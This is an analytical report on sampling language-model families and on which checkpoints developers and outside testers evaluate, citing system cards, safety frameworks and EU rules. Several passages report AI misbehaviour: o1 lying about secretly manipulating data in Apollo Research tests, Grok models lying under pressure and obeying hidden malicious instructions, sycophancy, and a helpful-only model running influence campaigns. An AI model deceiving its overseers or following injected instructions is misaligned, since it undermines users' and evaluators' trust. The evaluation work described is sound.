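Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, trace how linguists and biologists tried to solve the problem of counting related cases. Both fields began with balanced sampling, which keeps only cases that seem unrelated. In the 1980s the linguist Revere Perkins chose 50 languages, with no more than one from each major grouping or cultural area, but three of them, Ingassana, Maasai and Songhai, may be distantly related. Matthew Dryer instead divided the world into five large areas and accepted a pattern only if it held in all five. If there were no real tendency, so that each area was equally likely to lean either way, all five would lean in the predicted direction about 3% of the time.

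Balanced sampling discards most of the data, and the cases that remain may still be related. The alternative is to keep all the data and model the relationships. Family-level effects, like those in Jäger's analysis, are a simple way to do this, but they treat Spanish as equally close to Portuguese and Greek because all three are in the same family.

A tree of descent can represent those differences. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed that standard statistical tests exaggerate the evidence when species share ancestors, and biologists developed methods that take a tree into account. In one common model, the correlation between two relatives is e^(−λt), where *t* is the length of the path between them on the tree and λ sets how quickly the correlation falls as the path gets longer. With λ = 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.61 between two languages separated by a path of length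 1, and 0.14 between two separated by a path of length 4.

*Phylogenetic typology* (2021) combines trees from several language families with data from languages that have no known relatives. According to the paper, a single family rarely shows all the kinds of change a researcher needs to estimate, so the data should cover many lineages. The paper also acknowledges that trees leave out borrowing between languages. This is a serious limitation when trees are used to study language models, because developers often train one model on text generated by another, sometimes one from a different company.

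### Inferring a tree of language models

Developers seldom publish a model's full ancestry, so Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) tried in *PhyloLM* to infer it from the text that models write. They used a method from population genetics that compares how common different versions of a gene are in two populations. They treated each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and the possible continuations as versions of that gene.

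The researchers took 128 openings from recent collections of mathematical text or computer code and had each model continue each one 32 times. They compared only the first four characters, because models divide text into tokens differently. If P₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's continuations of opening *g* that begin with *a*, the similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

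where each sum covers all openings and continuations. The distance between the models is −log S. Suppose there is one opening, which the first model continues with "then" 80% of the time and "thus" 20%, while the second does so 60% and 40% of the time. Then S is 0.56 / √(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.94, and the distance is 0.06.

A standard algorithm uses these distances to draw a tree that places similar models on nearby branches. Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open and 45 closed models. The trees largely matched the known families, and the branches joined in the right order for five Mistral models whose history was public. The distances also helped predict benchmark scores for families that the researchers had left out when fitting the predictor.

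Other researchers have since found that models from the same family resemble each other in other kinds of behaviour. Bugaud grouped the 17 image models by their patterns of errors, and the groups partly matched the models' families, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Qiao and colleagues mapped models by their answers and found that a model's nearest neighbour usually came from the same series.

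These methods all measure resemblance and infer descent from it. A model trained on another company's outputs could be placed on that company's branch of the tree without sharing any weights with its models. A model made by merging the weights of two others has two parents, which an ordinary tree can't represent. Where a developer has published which base weights it used, a tester should rely on that information and use inferred distances to look for undisclosed relatives.

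### The 41 models and their five families

Trott and colleagues' study of the false-belief task shows how treating models as fixed or random changes a conclusion. They first tested each of the 41 models separately, correcting for multiple tests, and found that 14 were sensitive to what a character knew. This analysis treats the models as fixed, so their relatedness doesn't affect the result.

Trott and colleagues also analysed all the models together, letting the size of the effect vary from model to model. The average effect was −1.5 (standard error 0.37), with negative values meaning that the models responded in the right direction. The analysis treats the models as random but, as described, has no term for the five families. Their map of the results shows models clustering strongly by family, so the standard error is probably too small.

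With about eight models per family, a rough calculation gives a design effect of 3.2 if r is 0.3 and 6.8 if r is 0.8. At the lower r, the standard error would rise to about 0.66, and the average effect would be 2.3 standard errors from zero instead of four. At the higher r, the standard error would rise to about 0.96, and the average effect would be only 1.6 standard errors from zero. The effect could well be common among such models, but five families aren't enough to be confident about it if r is high.

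The proportion of 14 in 41 also depends on which models Trott and colleagues could run. They tested seven larger models separately, including the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and all seven showed the effect. Including these would raise the proportion from 34% to 44%. The researchers sensibly limit their claims to the models they observed. Their paired comparison of two prompt formats is easier to generalise from, because each of the 21 instruction-tuned models served as its own control. Asking a question instead of giving the model a sentence to complete raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 62%.

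### Populations made from one network

Training dozens of models from scratch is expensive. In *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2023) proposed making a population from a single network with a tool called PopulationLM. The tool randomly disables about 10% of the network's neurons and saves the pattern, called a mask, so that researchers can run a series of tests on the same altered network. A population of 50 is one network with 50 different masks.

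Roberts and colleagues applied this method to nine small models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. One experiment tested whether the models, like people, link a category more strongly to typical members, such as robins, than to unusual ones. This effect was weaker in the populations than in the intact networks, and they concluded that tests of single models tend to overstate how humanlike such behaviour is.

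This method disturbs one individual rather than sampling several. All 50 members have the same training data, starting values and post-training, so whatever is peculiar to that network is present in every member. The population can't show how a model trained from another seed or by another developer would behave. A researcher could just as easily create 5,000 masks as 50, which would shrink the p-values without adding any independently trained models.

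The effects may also be weaker because disabling parts of a network makes it worse at the task, just as damaging part of Heron 4 might stop it adding. The average of 50 damaged networks isn't obviously a better estimate of what a typical model does than one intact network. This objection is less serious at mild rates, such as 10%, for networks trained with some neurons switched off at random, because they have been trained to work under those conditions.

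Roberts and colleagues say that a behaviour that survives the disturbance is less likely to be a fragile accident. They don't claim that their populations resemble groups of people. This is a reasonable use of the method, which tests the robustness of one checkpoint, much as rewording a prompt does. To find out whether masks can stand in for separately trained models, a researcher could compare the spread across masks with the spread across the nine Pythia seeds of the same size. If the two spreads matched for many behaviours, masks could replace seeds and avoid the extra training, but they still couldn't replace models with different training data or developers.

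### A sampling design for a family claim

Suppose a developer sells 40 assistants under the name Kestrel, ten built from each of four base models. A tester has a budget of 600 conversations and wants to know how often Kestrel assistants give way. The tester could choose three assistants at random from each base model and run 50 conversations with each assistant.

If family effects have a standard deviation of 12 points, member effects have one of 9, and the overall rate is 60%, the precision depends on the claim:

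| Claim | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Average rate of the 40 existing assistants | 3 points |
| Average rate across Kestrel base models, including future ones | 7 points |
| Rate of one new assistant from a new base model | 16 points |

In the first claim, the four base models are fixed. The tester has sampled all of them, so differences between them add no error. In the other two claims, the base models are a random sample, and four is a small one. Doubling the number of conversations per assistant would hardly change the last two figures.

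Testing 24 assistants with 25 conversations each would reduce the first standard error to about 2.3 points, but each assistant's own rate would be uncertain by about 10 points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work each new model takes to set up.

The tester should also do the following:

- List every member before choosing any, and say which sense of "family" the list uses. If the developer doesn't disclose which assistants share base weights, compare their outputs for signs of close relatives.
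- Within each base model, cover the differences most likely to matter for the behaviour, such as size and post-training. Choose at random among the assistants that remain, rather than taking the most popular.
- Give every assistant the same questions under the same settings, so that question difficulty cancels out of the comparisons.
- Include a few base models with their own instruct versions if the claim is about what post-training does.
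- Report the average for each base model as well as the overall rate, and say whether that rate gives equal weight to every assistant or more weight to the ones people use most.

If the tester has money left to test one more assistant, they should first write down a predicted rate and range for it. A result far outside the range would suggest that the family varies more than the first twelve assistants did.

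## What developers and outside testers report about the version they tested

Anyone who wants to sample a model family, or apply someone else's result to it, has to know which version produced each published number. Developers report this in system cards, the test reports they publish when they release a model. Some name the exact version behind every result, while others use one name for several versions.

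### The dispute over o1

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. The full o1 followed on 5 December. OpenAI (2024) writes in the o1 system card that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models". It adds that figures for the production model may differ slightly because of its final parameters, system prompt and other factors.

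OpenAI's sentence about the family makes more sense as a statement that it tested several members, and many of the tables have a column for each. OpenAI can't have meant that each number holds for every member, because its tables show different scores for different members. One test checks whether models answer with a stereotype when the text doesn't contain enough information. The right response is that the answer is unknown, which o1 gave 96% of the time, o1-mini 88% and o1-preview 63%.

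In at least one case, though, a developer reported a result from one member of a family as a result for another. To estimate how often its models deceive users, OpenAI ran an automated monitor over about 100,000 answers written by o1-preview, then reported the result, 0.17%, as a rate for o1. Deception rates are a poor choice for this because they can differ between the two models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, put both in staged scenarios where they could secretly manipulate data, then questioned them about it. Of the runs in which the models had manipulated data, o1-preview gave deceptive answers in 71% and o1 in 99%.

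The public argument was about the tests OpenAI runs under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. These check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, manipulate people, or work autonomously. OpenAI tested a "near-final" version of o1, and some results looked odd. Given 12 attempts at each task, this version solved 13% of university-level hacking challenges, while the older o1-preview solved 25%. OpenAI said this was largely because o1-preview followed instructions better.

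Readers asked how OpenAI's o1 could be worse than its own preview. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected replies from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. Roon said the company had run the Preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well than the released o1. Roon said OpenAI hadn't repeated the tests because progress was so fast that it had to write these reports more often, and because the tests were more for certifying that a model isn't dangerous than for showing off its abilities.

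Carrying the results over in this way relies on premises 3 and 4 of the argument from shared causes. Premise 3 is easy to grant, because a near-final checkpoint and the release share nearly all their training. When the claim is that a model *lacks* an ability, premise 4 becomes the assumption that the remaining training didn't add it. Mowshowitz rejects premise 4, and Roon's replies that the released model is better support him. Mowshowitz also doubts premise 1, because the scores were so low that he wouldn't trust them as a measure of what even the earlier checkpoint could do.

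Mowshowitz is right that testing a weaker checkpoint errs in the dangerous direction. If a weak checkpoint can do something, a stronger one probably can too, so a tester can use the weak one to show that an ability exists. But the tester needs the strongest version to show that a model is harmless. OpenAI describes its Preparedness results as a lower bound on capability. Its low rating for o1's hacking ability may still have been correct, because o1-preview had received the same rating with better scores. But that is reassuring only if the released o1 wasn't far ahead of o1-preview, and Roon called the released model "better in every meaningful way".

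The title of Mowshowitz's post goes further than his evidence. OpenAI identified the near-final version only in the Preparedness part of the card, and Roon said that "some" of the benchmarks hadn't used the release version. Neither statement confirms Mowshowitz's assumption that the ordinary refusal tests used the wrong checkpoint. He also assumes that METR, a research nonprofit that tests how well models carry out long tasks, had the final o1, although OpenAI states that METR had an earlier checkpoint. The labels were vague enough that an attentive critic could distrust results that may have been sound and mistake METR's results for tests of the final model.

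### Naming the exceptions

OpenAI was more specific a few weeks later, in its *o3 mini system card* from January 2025. It reports that a near-final checkpoint was used for red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour, and for two persuasion studies with human participants. Every other evaluation, it says, used the final model. OpenAI also states that the risk recommendations based on the near-final checkpoint "remain valid" for the release. Readers who doubt premise 4 can tell which results to discount.

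xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers the matter in one sentence, which states that all the evaluations used a near-final release checkpoint. xAI doesn't describe what changed between that checkpoint and the product, so its readers have to take premise 4 on trust.

For Grok 4 Fast, the settings may matter more than the last days of training. On a test that pressures models to say things they don't believe, the model lied in 47% of cases with reasoning on and 63% with reasoning off. Adding a short instruction to be truthful reduced these rates to 21% and 54%. xAI writes in one passage that it has implemented an honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed system prompt doesn't contain one, so a customer who knows the exact checkpoint still can't tell whether to expect 47% or 21% with reasoning on.

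By April 2026 the company had changed its default. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless the text states otherwise. Grok 4.20 can also run in two modes, with one agent or with several working together, and xAI reports some results for each:

| Test of Grok 4.20 | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change to suit the user's stated beliefs | 35% | 38% |
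| Error in the model's stated confidence | 19 points | 26 points |
| Lies under pressure | 27% | not reported |
| Carries out harmful tasks as an agent | 30% | not reported |
| Obeys malicious instructions hidden in its material | 33% | not reported |

xAI explains the first of the gaps. The honesty test replaces the system prompt, which would interfere with the instructions that each of the several agents receives. That is a good reason to leave the test out, but someone who uses the multi-agent mode still has no honesty result for it. Applying the 27% figure would mean relying on premise 2, and the difference in stated confidence suggests that the two modes don't always behave alike.

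### Two versions called GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o put a new checkpoint under the same product name. Since August 2026, one name has covered two checkpoints at the same time. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) announced new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for everyday use in ChatGPT, while OpenAI's coding tool Codex and a product called ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month.

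The version tested affects at least some scores. In one test of biology requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, the July version of Sol gave unsafe answers 8.9% of the time and the August version 5.5%. OpenAI describes the new models as on par with the earlier release. With 300 prompts, a gap of that size could easily be chance, but with 3,000 it would be about five standard errors. Either way, readers need the month as well as the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" to know which rate is meant.

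The August document contains three different arguments for not testing the released weights. They aren't equally strong.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI tested "near-final, representative checkpoints" of both models. Its reason is that it added no new training designed to advance hacking ability between those checkpoints and the launch. This is premise 4, stated openly with a reason that readers can assess. The o1 case shows a weakness in that reason, because training that isn't about hacking can still raise a hacking score. Roon said the released o1 was better at following instructions than the tested one, and OpenAI had itself named instruction-following as the main reason o1-preview solved more hacking challenges. OpenAI's case is stronger this time because the new checkpoints performed much like the July models, so there is no sign of a rapid change.

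OpenAI skipped its tests of whether the August Sol could speed up AI research, reasoning that it had scored similarly to the July Sol on several general tests of intelligence and that the July Sol had been below the threshold. This inference assumes that research ability moves together with general scores when one model receives further training. A correlation across many different models wouldn't establish this, because differences between models don't show how a single model changes with training. The inference is a reasonable guess for a small update, but a weak one if the update included training on research tasks.

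The remaining omission doesn't require an assumption about related models. OpenAI uses the majority result of three tests to judge whether a model can design dangerous new biological agents. The August models had already scored below the threshold on two, so the omitted third test couldn't have changed the verdict. OpenAI reports that the July version of Sol scored 0.529 on that test, below the 0.600 threshold, but the verdict doesn't depend on this score.

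OpenAI also extends a result from one model to another when it classifies both Sol and Luna as "High" for cybersecurity, the level that calls for extra safeguards. Sol passed the relevant threshold on a test of attacks on web applications, but Luna didn't. In simulated computer networks, Sol succeeded in 10 of 12 scenarios and Luna in 8 of 13. However, Luna exceeded the threshold on a set of hacking puzzles, so its classification has some direct support. If that classification is wrong, Luna has some unnecessary safeguards. If OpenAI had extended a "safe" verdict from Luna to Sol on the same evidence, it would have released a capable hacking model without the extra safeguards.

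OpenAI measures safety at the lowest reasoning effort, because that covers most use, and capability at the highest, because it wants an upper limit. Paying customers can choose the effort with a slider, so a customer who always selects the maximum is using a configuration that OpenAI tested for dangerous knowledge but not for how it responds to someone in distress.

OpenAI notes that its scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. Someone who compares a score from a model's own system card with one from a later card may be comparing two checkpoints, and possibly two editions of the test.

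### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Fable's filters are classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the development of advanced AI, and copying the model's abilities into another model. For each test in the models' joint system card, Anthropic chose either Mythos, to show what the weights can do, or Fable, to show what the public gets.

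On hacking tests, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detected the requests and Opus 4.8 answered them instead. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had broadly comparable scores on most other capability tests, where the classifiers stay inactive. Anthropic audited Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour and separately investigated Fable 5 with the safeguards on.

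Anthropic explicitly extends another result, writing that Mythos 5 "(and by extension Fable 5)" resists malicious attacks on AI agents about as well as its recent predecessors. Like Anthropic's claim about Fable's alignment, this inference needs only premise 2. The figures make it fairly safe, because even if a classifier hands a request to Opus 4.8, that model performed similarly on the same kind of test.

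What happens after a classifier intervenes on a request to Fable 5 depends on where the user sent it. In Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. The main interface for software developers blocks the request by default and returns a reason, although a developer can have another model answer. Two testers could therefore send Fable 5 the same biology question on the same day, and one would score an answer from Opus while the other recorded a refusal.

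The configuration also changed soon after the launch. Anthropic published the card on 9 June, and by 11 June it had changed the safeguard on AI development so that those requests also went to an Opus model. That day it also corrected charts in three sections that had labelled Fable's scores as Mythos's. The charts covered coding and office tasks, where the two score alike, so the mistake probably misled few people. The same mistake on a chart of hacking ability would have credited a restricted model with the performance of Opus 4.8.

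In September, Anthropic used the same arrangement for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and promised that each section would name the configuration it tested. But it describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, which fits the product that vetted customers use, and in another as having none, which fits a test version with its safeguards switched off. Results from a test without safeguards may not apply to the version of Mythos 5.1 that a hospital uses.

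### Versions trained to refuse less

When a model refuses a question, testers can't tell whether it could have answered correctly. Suppose Heron 4 could correctly answer 80% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions but refuses half of the set at random. It would score 40%, and a tester who took that score as a measure of its ability would underestimate its ability by half.

Developers have several ways to account for refusals when they measure what a model can do. Anthropic makes what it calls a helpful-only version, which lacks the training and other safeguards that make a model decline harmful requests. OpenAI used a similar "pre-mitigation" version of o1, which had different post-training and never received the final safety training. For one biology test of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported a second score that counts every refusal or evasive answer as correct. Counted that way, Heron 4 would score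 90%, the 40% it answered correctly plus the 50% it refused. A helpful-only Heron 4 would score about 80%, if removing the refusals didn't change what it knows.

When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for biological weapons risks, it used an earlier helpful-only version for expert red-teaming, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests on known weapons. It did not directly compare this version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. Despite its training, the helpful-only version also showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the tasks, but Anthropic judged that this didn't change its conclusions.

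For known weapons, the gap between versions hardly matters, because Anthropic already treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. A higher score wouldn't change that decision. For novel weapons, Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of its threshold, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, so a modest difference between the versions could matter. Anthropic ran the automated tests for this threshold on the final model, along with an exercise in which pairs of biologists and AI experts designed defences against a crop disease. Two of the three teams without specialists in the disease outperformed all three teams that had them. That result came closest to crossing the threshold, and it doesn't depend on the untested comparison between versions, although the trial in which teams planned catastrophic attacks does.

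Tests of a helpful-only version can't establish the released model's refusal rate, because the developer has deliberately changed that behaviour. Premise 4 of the argument from shared causes is therefore false by design. For example, the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the test seems to have become too easy and the targets weren't real people. Even a conclusive result would have shown what the model can do without training to refuse. Testers would have to measure separately how often the public version agrees to run such a campaign.

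The two measurements are more useful together. Suppose the released Heron 4 refuses a dangerous question 95% of the time, and the helpful-only version answers it correctly. A user who asks once has a 5% chance of getting the answer. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance, a user who tried 20 would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). If someone steals the weights, the refusal rate may no longer matter, since a few hundred training examples have been enough to remove refusals from other models.

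Safeguards outside the weights also need their own tests. OpenAI measures GPT-5.6's refusals without its production filters to check the model's own behaviour. If the filters work, users should see a lower rate of unsafe answers than these tests find. Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed the problem on its own website by changing the system prompt, but a company that builds on the same weights with its own prompt doesn't automatically get the fix.

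### What outside testers receive

Outside testers often have to start before the final version exists. From October to early December 2024, OpenAI gave its o1 red-teamers snapshots at different stages of training and safety work, and it released the model on 5 December. Testers couldn't assume that their October results held for later snapshots or the released model, because further training could have fixed flaws or introduced new ones.

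xAI still followed this pattern with Grok 4.20. Its own results came from the final checkpoint, but outside evaluators had an early version, both for testing refusals and for an audit of deception and scheming. An independent "no problem found" would therefore rest on a different checkpoint from xAI's own figures, and the two wouldn't fully check each other. If the outsiders found a problem, xAI could reply that it had since fixed it, and nobody outside could tell without another test.

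Outside testers evaluated an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic said their findings did not carry over unchanged to the released model.

Testing an early version is more useful for claims about capabilities. METR labels its entry for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, as an early version, and estimates that it could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. If later training left that ability intact, the figure is a reasonable minimum for the released version. It can't serve as a maximum, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

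METR's work on o1 shows that the tester's set-up can affect results as much as the choice of snapshot. With simple supporting software, the early version of o1 seemed to do worse than an existing public model. After METR adapted the software, the same version performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still judged that roughly 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, with causes such as misuse of the tools, and it didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. A final checkpoint tested with the original software could have looked weaker than the early version did with the adapted software.

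Developers can reduce these problems by giving outsiders more than one version. Under its compliance rules, Anthropic has external evaluators test versions with and without training against harmful behaviour. The same evaluators can then measure both the model's knowledge and how readily it refuses. They still cannot tell whether either version matches the released model unless they also receive the final weights or Anthropic publishes a comparison.

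### When the tested version counts as the released one

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has a criterion in its index for whether companies test the version they release. In the late-2025 edition, under biological and chemical risks, the institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had run their final rounds of safety evaluations on the released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It made no such note for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4, which may mean that the versions differed or only that the companies didn't say.

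Limiting the criterion to the *final* rounds is sensible. Developers test throughout training, and a rule that counted every early test against them would discourage early testing. But applied to the system cards discussed above, the criterion seldom produces a simple yes or no:

| System card | Did the final tests use the released version? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | No for severe risks, unclear for the rest |
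| xAI, Grok 4 Fast | No, near-final throughout |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Yes for xAI's tests, no for outside testers |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 in August | No for cybersecurity, yes for most other tests |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes by default, no for much of the work on biological weapons |

A "no" can also mean different things. xAI tested a near-final Grok 4 Fast without giving a reason, while Anthropic tested a helpful-only model because the released one would have refused the questions. Penalising both equally would encourage developers to run capability tests on models that refuse many of the questions. A "yes" doesn't cover how the model was configured, so a company could test the exact weights with a protective system prompt, sell them without it and still meet the criterion.

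The index would be more informative if it recorded, for each result, which checkpoint and settings the tester used and what evidence connects them to the product. For automated tests, that evidence takes little work to gather. Suppose a developer has run its hacking tests on a near-final checkpoint and repeats 100 of the tasks on the release. If the two checkpoints get different results on 20 of the tasks, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is about √0.2/√100, or 4.5 percentage points. An improvement of more than about 9 points would be hard to attribute to chance, so the developer would have reason to repeat the rest of the tests. Trials with people are harder to repeat. Anthropic's catastrophic-attack trial, for example, needed five teams of three. For those, a developer could run the automated tests on both versions and publish the comparison, which would provide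 some evidence of whether the versions are similar, rather than just an expectation that they are.

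## When a new variant needs its own evaluation under safety frameworks and law

A developer that compares two versions of a model still has to decide how large a difference calls for new tests. Several AI companies have written rules for this into their safety frameworks, which set out how they look for and respond to severe risks. Lawmakers followed, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

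Most of these rules depend on capability or computing power, so a variant that changes neither very much is a useful test case. Suppose Heron 4's developer trains it on another 10,000 conversations to make a companion app. The companion's benchmark scores stay within a point of Heron 4's, but it refuses 80% of dangerous requests, compared with 95% for Heron 4, and it plays a warm character who rarely disagrees with anyone. Fine-tuning on this scale has changed refusals in several open models. In another version, a different company licenses Heron 4's weights and does the same training.

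### What triggers a new assessment at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the most detailed rule of the three developers compared here. Google counts two checkpoints as the same model if their "base capabilities stem primarily from the same foundational training run", which is close to a lineage. Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, it carries out a critical capability assessment. This tests how close the model is to abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a chemical weapon. A later version needs another assessment only if it meets both of these conditions:

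1. It has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
2. Google believes the increase "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

To check for an increase, Google compares checkpoints after each round of post-training, using their size, origin and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. It compares each checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment, so that small changes don't add up unnoticed. Suppose Google treats a 5-point rise in a hacking score as material, and three updates in a row each add 2 points. No update would look material compared with the one before it, but the third would be 6 points above the last fully assessed checkpoint.

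The companion wouldn't need a new assessment, because its capabilities haven't increased. That is reasonable if Google had cleared the original model because it lacked dangerous abilities, since a model that can't help design a weapon is hardly more dangerous if it doesn't refuse requests for that help.

It is less reasonable if the original had those abilities and Google accepted it because of its safeguards, which can include training the model to refuse. In that case, a governance body at Google has to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external release. The framework's word "model" can mean a single version, so a strict reader could argue that the companion needs its own finding. But the framework doesn't explicitly require a new finding when refusals drop.

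Google also decides for itself whether an increase is material. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

### Anthropic's move from fixed intervals to periodic reports

Anthropic used to have a numerical rule for when to reassess a model. From October 2024, it carried out a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute, a measure of the scale of training, had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training. The interval had previously been three months. According to Anthropic (2026), one round of tests under the three-month interval finished three days late, and the delay improved the results. The company concluded that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

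The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, does not include these numbers. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering every model publicly available on a chosen date. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of a newly released model only if the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

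A companion made from a Claude model wouldn't meet that condition. It would appear in the next Risk Report. The coverage date can be 30 days before publication, and reports can be six months apart, so a model released just after one coverage date might not appear in a report for about seven months. A version withdrawn within days, like OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, might not appear at all.

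For models that Anthropic uses only internally, the trigger is a finding that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated AI research that significantly exceed those it has already analysed. Anthropic then publishes an analysis within 30 days. A model can become riskier without becoming more capable, for instance if further training makes it more deceptive. The rule for internal models would therefore cover some changes in behaviour that the rule for public models would not. This seems odd, although the policy is about catastrophic risks, and Anthropic may expect the worst of these to appear first in models with extensive access to its own systems.

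The policy partly addresses weakened refusals. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to either keep its practice consistent with that description or report noteworthy departures. If the described safeguards included refusals, the companion's lower refusal rate could count as a noteworthy departure, and readers would generally learn of it in the next report.

### OpenAI's framework and its rewrite

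OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 15 April 2025 focuses on three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

OpenAI's framework applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing safeguards report addresses the risks. It covers an incremental update or a distilled model if the model shows an unexpectedly large increase in capability. It also covers a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as opening it to fine-tuning, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* says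 that OpenAI can also revisit an existing assessment when new data appears.

OpenAI has no reason to repeat its capability tests, because the companion's capabilities are unchanged. If the original model was rated High and its safeguards report relied on refusals, there is a good argument that the report no longer covers the companion. The new personality wouldn't matter, because sycophancy falls outside all three categories. OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o ten days after the date on this framework, and the known change in personality would not have required a new assessment.

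These rules may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says its models are approaching or crossing thresholds from a document that largely dates to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still using the framework on 1 September, when it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

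### Relying on a stronger sibling

Developers often release a large model together with smaller, cheaper ones, and would like to avoid repeating every dangerous-capability test on each. Anthropic's rule for public releases in effect allows this, because once the company has analysed its most capable model, a weaker model in the same family can't be "significantly more capable" than every model already analysed. The weaker model must still appear in the next Risk Report, where Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings".

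Anthropic applied the same reasoning when it released Claude Opus 4.5, promising a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A model no more capable than Opus 4.5 would not have needed a report under that promise.

At Google, a weaker model in a family may not need a full assessment if it comes from the same foundational training run as a model Google has already assessed, since it is then a version of that model. It may also not need one if it comes from a different run and falls well short of Google's best models, because it then isn't a frontier model under the framework's definition. Google DeepMind says it may still check whether a model of this second kind needs an assessment.

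If a model can't do a task, that is good evidence that a weaker model in the same family can't either, provided that the second model is weaker at the skill the task requires. Suppose Heron 4 can't plan the synthesis of a nerve agent, but the developer gave the smaller Heron Mini extra training in chemistry. Heron Mini's lower general scores would be poor evidence of whether it can plan the synthesis, and a short chemistry test would be much better.

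A stronger model's test results give little support for claims about a weaker sibling's refusals, honesty or sycophancy, because these don't rise or fall reliably with capability. If testers cleared the stronger model because it lacked a dangerous capability, that finding can also apply to the weaker sibling. But if the stronger model had the capability and was cleared because of its safeguards, testers need evidence that the sibling has the same safeguards and that they work equally well.

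### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice from July 2025. Under the Code, a signatory can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The signatory judges this separately for each systemic risk, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

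The earlier model has to qualify as a safe reference model:

- It came onto the market before publication of the Code's safety chapter, or it has gone through the Code's full process and its developer has found the risks acceptable.
- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a developer's own models.
- There are no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable.

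The new model then has to meet conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question.
- On relevant quick benchmarks, it scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards or access to tools that could foreseeably increase the risk.
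- There are no other reasonable grounds for thinking the risk has increased.

A model that meets them can do without the independent external evaluation that the Code normally requires.

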